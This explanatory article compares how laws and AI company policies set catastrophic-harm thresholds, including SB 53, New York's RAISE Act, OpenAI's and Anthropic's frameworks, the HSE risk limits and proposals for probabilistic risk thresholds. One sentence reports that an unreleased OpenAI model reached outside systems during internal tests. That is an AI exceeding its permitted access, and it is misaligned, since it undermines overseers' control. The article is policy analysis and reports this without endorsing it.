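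New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, copies California's definition and takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes falls in share value from property damage.

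The original New York act also banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York halved its threshold, but the amendments removed that ban, so crossing the threshold now matters much less. While California's SB 53 was still a bill, its threshold also fell by half, from more than 100 people in one State Assembly committee analysis to more than 50 in a later one. Both laws could still lose their force, because the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

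The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines "systemic risk" by kind of danger rather than by number of deaths. Chin lists these dangers as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code set their own limits for each. After an incident, a company may have to report even a single death linked to its model.

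### Company policies

A footnote in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI writes that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safety measures also cover smaller harms.

OpenAI now has a second, lower threshold. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it follows the new laws. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a trade article, the framework uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. But OpenAI (2026) said that the older policy remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. That policy may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)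 reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had almost the same numbers as OpenAI's. It gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe, and required an AI model to have directly caused the harm. California's law is less strict about cause, since it only requires a model to contribute materially to the harm.

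Companies decide how to handle a model by testing its abilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" that could lead to severe harm, but it doesn't attach a death toll to them. Anthropic's 2026 decisions about its Claude models also depended on capability thresholds for known and novel weapons.

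| Rule | Deaths | Share of the world's population | How many times larger 830 million is | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | no number | – | – | Four kinds of danger |
| SB 53, California | more than 50 | 0.0000006% | 17 million | Serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | more than 50 | 0.0000006% | 17 million | Same as California |
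| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 | 0.0000012% | 8.3 million | Serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands | 0.00001–0.0001% | 83,000–830,000 | Grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | thousands | 0.00001–0.0001% | 83,000–830,000 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | no number | – | – | Capability levels |
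| Tenth-in-five-years threshold | 830 million | 10% | 1 | None |

In the rows for OpenAI and Anthropic, "thousands" means 1,000 to 10,000. Researchers sometimes use a number between that range and a tenth of humanity. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, which is a few hundred times fewer than a tenth of humanity.

### Why the thresholds are so far apart

A forecasting threshold is used only to judge afterwards whether a prediction came true. It works best if the event is so large that nobody can dispute whether it happened, and it still works if the event never happens. But a law that applied only after 830 million deaths would come too late to prevent them.

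SB 53 therefore addresses the risk of harm before any harm occurs. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess new models against it, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or tell the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger. If a model turns out to be harmless, the company has mostly just done extra paperwork. That makes a low threshold easier to defend than if crossing it stopped a model's release, as it could have under New York's original act.

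A developer can't tell in advance how many people a dangerous ability might kill. A model that can help someone make a virus could contribute to anywhere from 50 to 50 million deaths, depending on the virus, the attacker and the response. A threshold of 50 deaths covers nearly all of that range. If the threshold were 830 million, a developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the outbreak would probably be smaller.

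### How often have past events crossed the lower thresholds?

Data from EM-DAT, a disaster database at a Belgian university, suggest that very roughly 100 disasters a year, including floods, storms, epidemics, fires and shipwrecks, kill at least 50 people each. Two or three a year kill at least 1,000. Wars add to both counts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden recorded 61 conflicts involving a government in 2024, and 11 of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year.

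Events with at least a million deaths are much rarer. Samotsvety count four such pandemics in the past 100 years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Adding equally deadly wars and famines brings the total to about 20, or one every five years. The last column below compares these rates with the historical rate of losing a tenth of humanity, about 0.1% a year.

| Deaths | Events a year | Events for each loss of a tenth of humanity |
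|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | about 150 | 150,000 |
| At least 1,000 | about 14 | 14,000 |
| At least 1 million | about 0.2 | 200 |

These figures are all order-of-magnitude estimates, and they count a long war once for each year that it is deadly enough. They still show that crossing a low threshold is almost no evidence that a global catastrophe is coming. Someone who had warned that human survival was at risk after every disaster with 50 deaths would have been wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

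AI disasters may be different. The 2026 expert panel's medians for 2050 were 62% for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and 5% for an AI catastrophe with rapid progress. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, those probabilities imply

$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.62)}{-\ln(1-0.05)} \approx 19$$

smaller events for each catastrophe. With slow progress, the ratio is about 96. Both are thousands of times lower than the ratio for disasters in general. The comparison is rough, since the smaller events include some that do damage without killing anyone. But if the experts are even approximately right, an AI system that killed 50 people would be a far more serious warning than a shipwreck that killed 50.

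The damage threshold is even easier to cross. In the United States alone, 27 weather disasters each did at least $1 billion of damage in 2024. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, cost an estimated $10 billion. Some of that cost was lost business, which might not count as property damage under SB 53. Still, the first AI incident to cross California's threshold could easily be a cyberattack that kills nobody. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars would exclude every cyberattack so far.

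Higher thresholds miss events that a government would want to prevent. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. If an AI model had given the cult expert help, the attack would have crossed California's threshold, because the law counts serious injuries, but fallen far short of OpenAI's.

California's threshold also has gaps, because it applies only to single incidents and to frontier models. A thousand separate suicides that a chatbot had encouraged would not add up to a catastrophe. The threshold also leaves out models trained with less than $10^{26}$ operations, but as training becomes more efficient, these may be able to do what only the largest models could do a year or two earlier.

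A threshold of a million deaths avoids most of these false alarms, and there are enough historical cases to give a usable base rate. Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years at 10%, compared with 22% for a natural pandemic and 23% for war. Individual estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. Past rates can help with forecasting pandemics and wars, but for AI the forecasters mostly had to rely on their own views about how soon superintelligence would arrive.

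### Can companies game the numbers?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, argues that companies have not justified why a catastrophe should begin at thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage rather than hundreds of millions. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could argue for a higher death toll so that its own system falls into a lower risk class with lighter rules. Countries that chose different thresholds could also end up in conflict. Kasirzadeh proposes that international working groups agree on both the threshold and the reasons for it.

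The first criticism also applies to the threshold of a tenth of humanity, which is a convention too, but the second doesn't, because nobody escapes a legal duty when a forecasting website changes its threshold. The second criticism is also weaker against the state laws, since a company can't change a number set by a legislature. But SB 53 lets each large developer define the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid the rules would therefore argue about whether a risk was "material", not about the figure of 50.

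Thresholds set in vague words are even more open to dispute than those set with badly chosen numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help an AI model might give someone making a biological weapon. The phrase refers to the right danger, but without a number, two evaluators could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

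Kasirzadeh also objects to judging one model at a time. Several models could each stay below a threshold and still cause a catastrophe together, for instance if an attacker used each for a different part of the work. A threshold that requires a model to "directly" cause the harm would also leave out an arms race that AI had helped to start.

### Setting a limit on probability as well as harm

Other dangerous industries limit how likely a disaster can be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies instead use their models' capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

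*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies and regulators set limits of this kind too. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. A company would first choose this threshold, then map the steps by which a model could lead to that harm, and finally work out the capability threshold, which is the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. Ordinary model tests could then guide most decisions, but the company would have a reason for where it had set the capability threshold.

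Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a limit that starts at the same number of deaths as California's law. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a major industrial site is intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likelier than one in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extends this limit to other death tolls by assuming that an accident with twice as many deaths must be half as likely. For $N$ deaths the highest tolerable yearly probability is then

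$$F(N) = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{N} = \frac{0.01}{N}.$$

The limit on the chance per year is one in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, one in 100 million for a million deaths, and one in 83 billion for 830 million deaths. The 2026 expert panel's forecast for an AI catastrophe, assuming rapid progress, averages 0.14% a year, which is more than 100 million times the limit for 830 million deaths.

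That comparison stretches the rule much too far. HSE wrote it for places such as chemical plants, and warns that it may not suit even a burst dam. Regulators also set very different limits for smaller disasters. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of one in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances, and a Swiss limit of one in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels.

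HSE's limit for individuals gives a fairer test, because it doesn't depend on how many people die at once. HSE regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If a tenth of humanity died, an average person would have a one-in-ten chance of being among the dead. The panel's forecast therefore implies a yearly risk to each person of

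$$0.0014 \times 0.1 = \frac{1.4}{10{,}000},$$

which is slightly above the limit. The 2022 superforecasters' rate of 0.03% a year gives 0.3 in 10,000. HSE would tolerate a risk of that size only if the people responsible had reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. So by the standard that Britain applies to a factory, AI is either unacceptable or in need of every reasonable precaution, depending on which forecasters are right.

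The difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without settling them, at least until the estimates improve. They also expect companies to be tempted to produce low estimates. One of their safeguards is to split a danger such as a biological attack into stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and ask different experts about each. An expert who sees only one stage can't easily steer the total. But a bias that all the experts share would multiply. If experts on five stages each gave an estimate 20% too low, the combined estimate would be

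$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

of the true value.

Setting the limit in advance at least makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Later researchers have taken up the idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. One framework, which refers only to "severe public safety risks", scores 0% on that measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists several 2025 proposals for numerical risk tiers and for estimating risk from detailed scenarios.

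Some campaigners reject the idea of an acceptable probability. They want "red lines" modelled on the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright. A red line requires no risk estimate, but someone still has to define exactly what developers may not build.

A limit on each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If 50 models each had a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% a year. Many companies make this harder to notice by measuring only "marginal risk", the amount a new model adds to the risk that already exists. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the existing risk should include the risk from rival companies' models. If it does, each company could truthfully report that its newest model adds almost no risk, while the total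 keeps rising.
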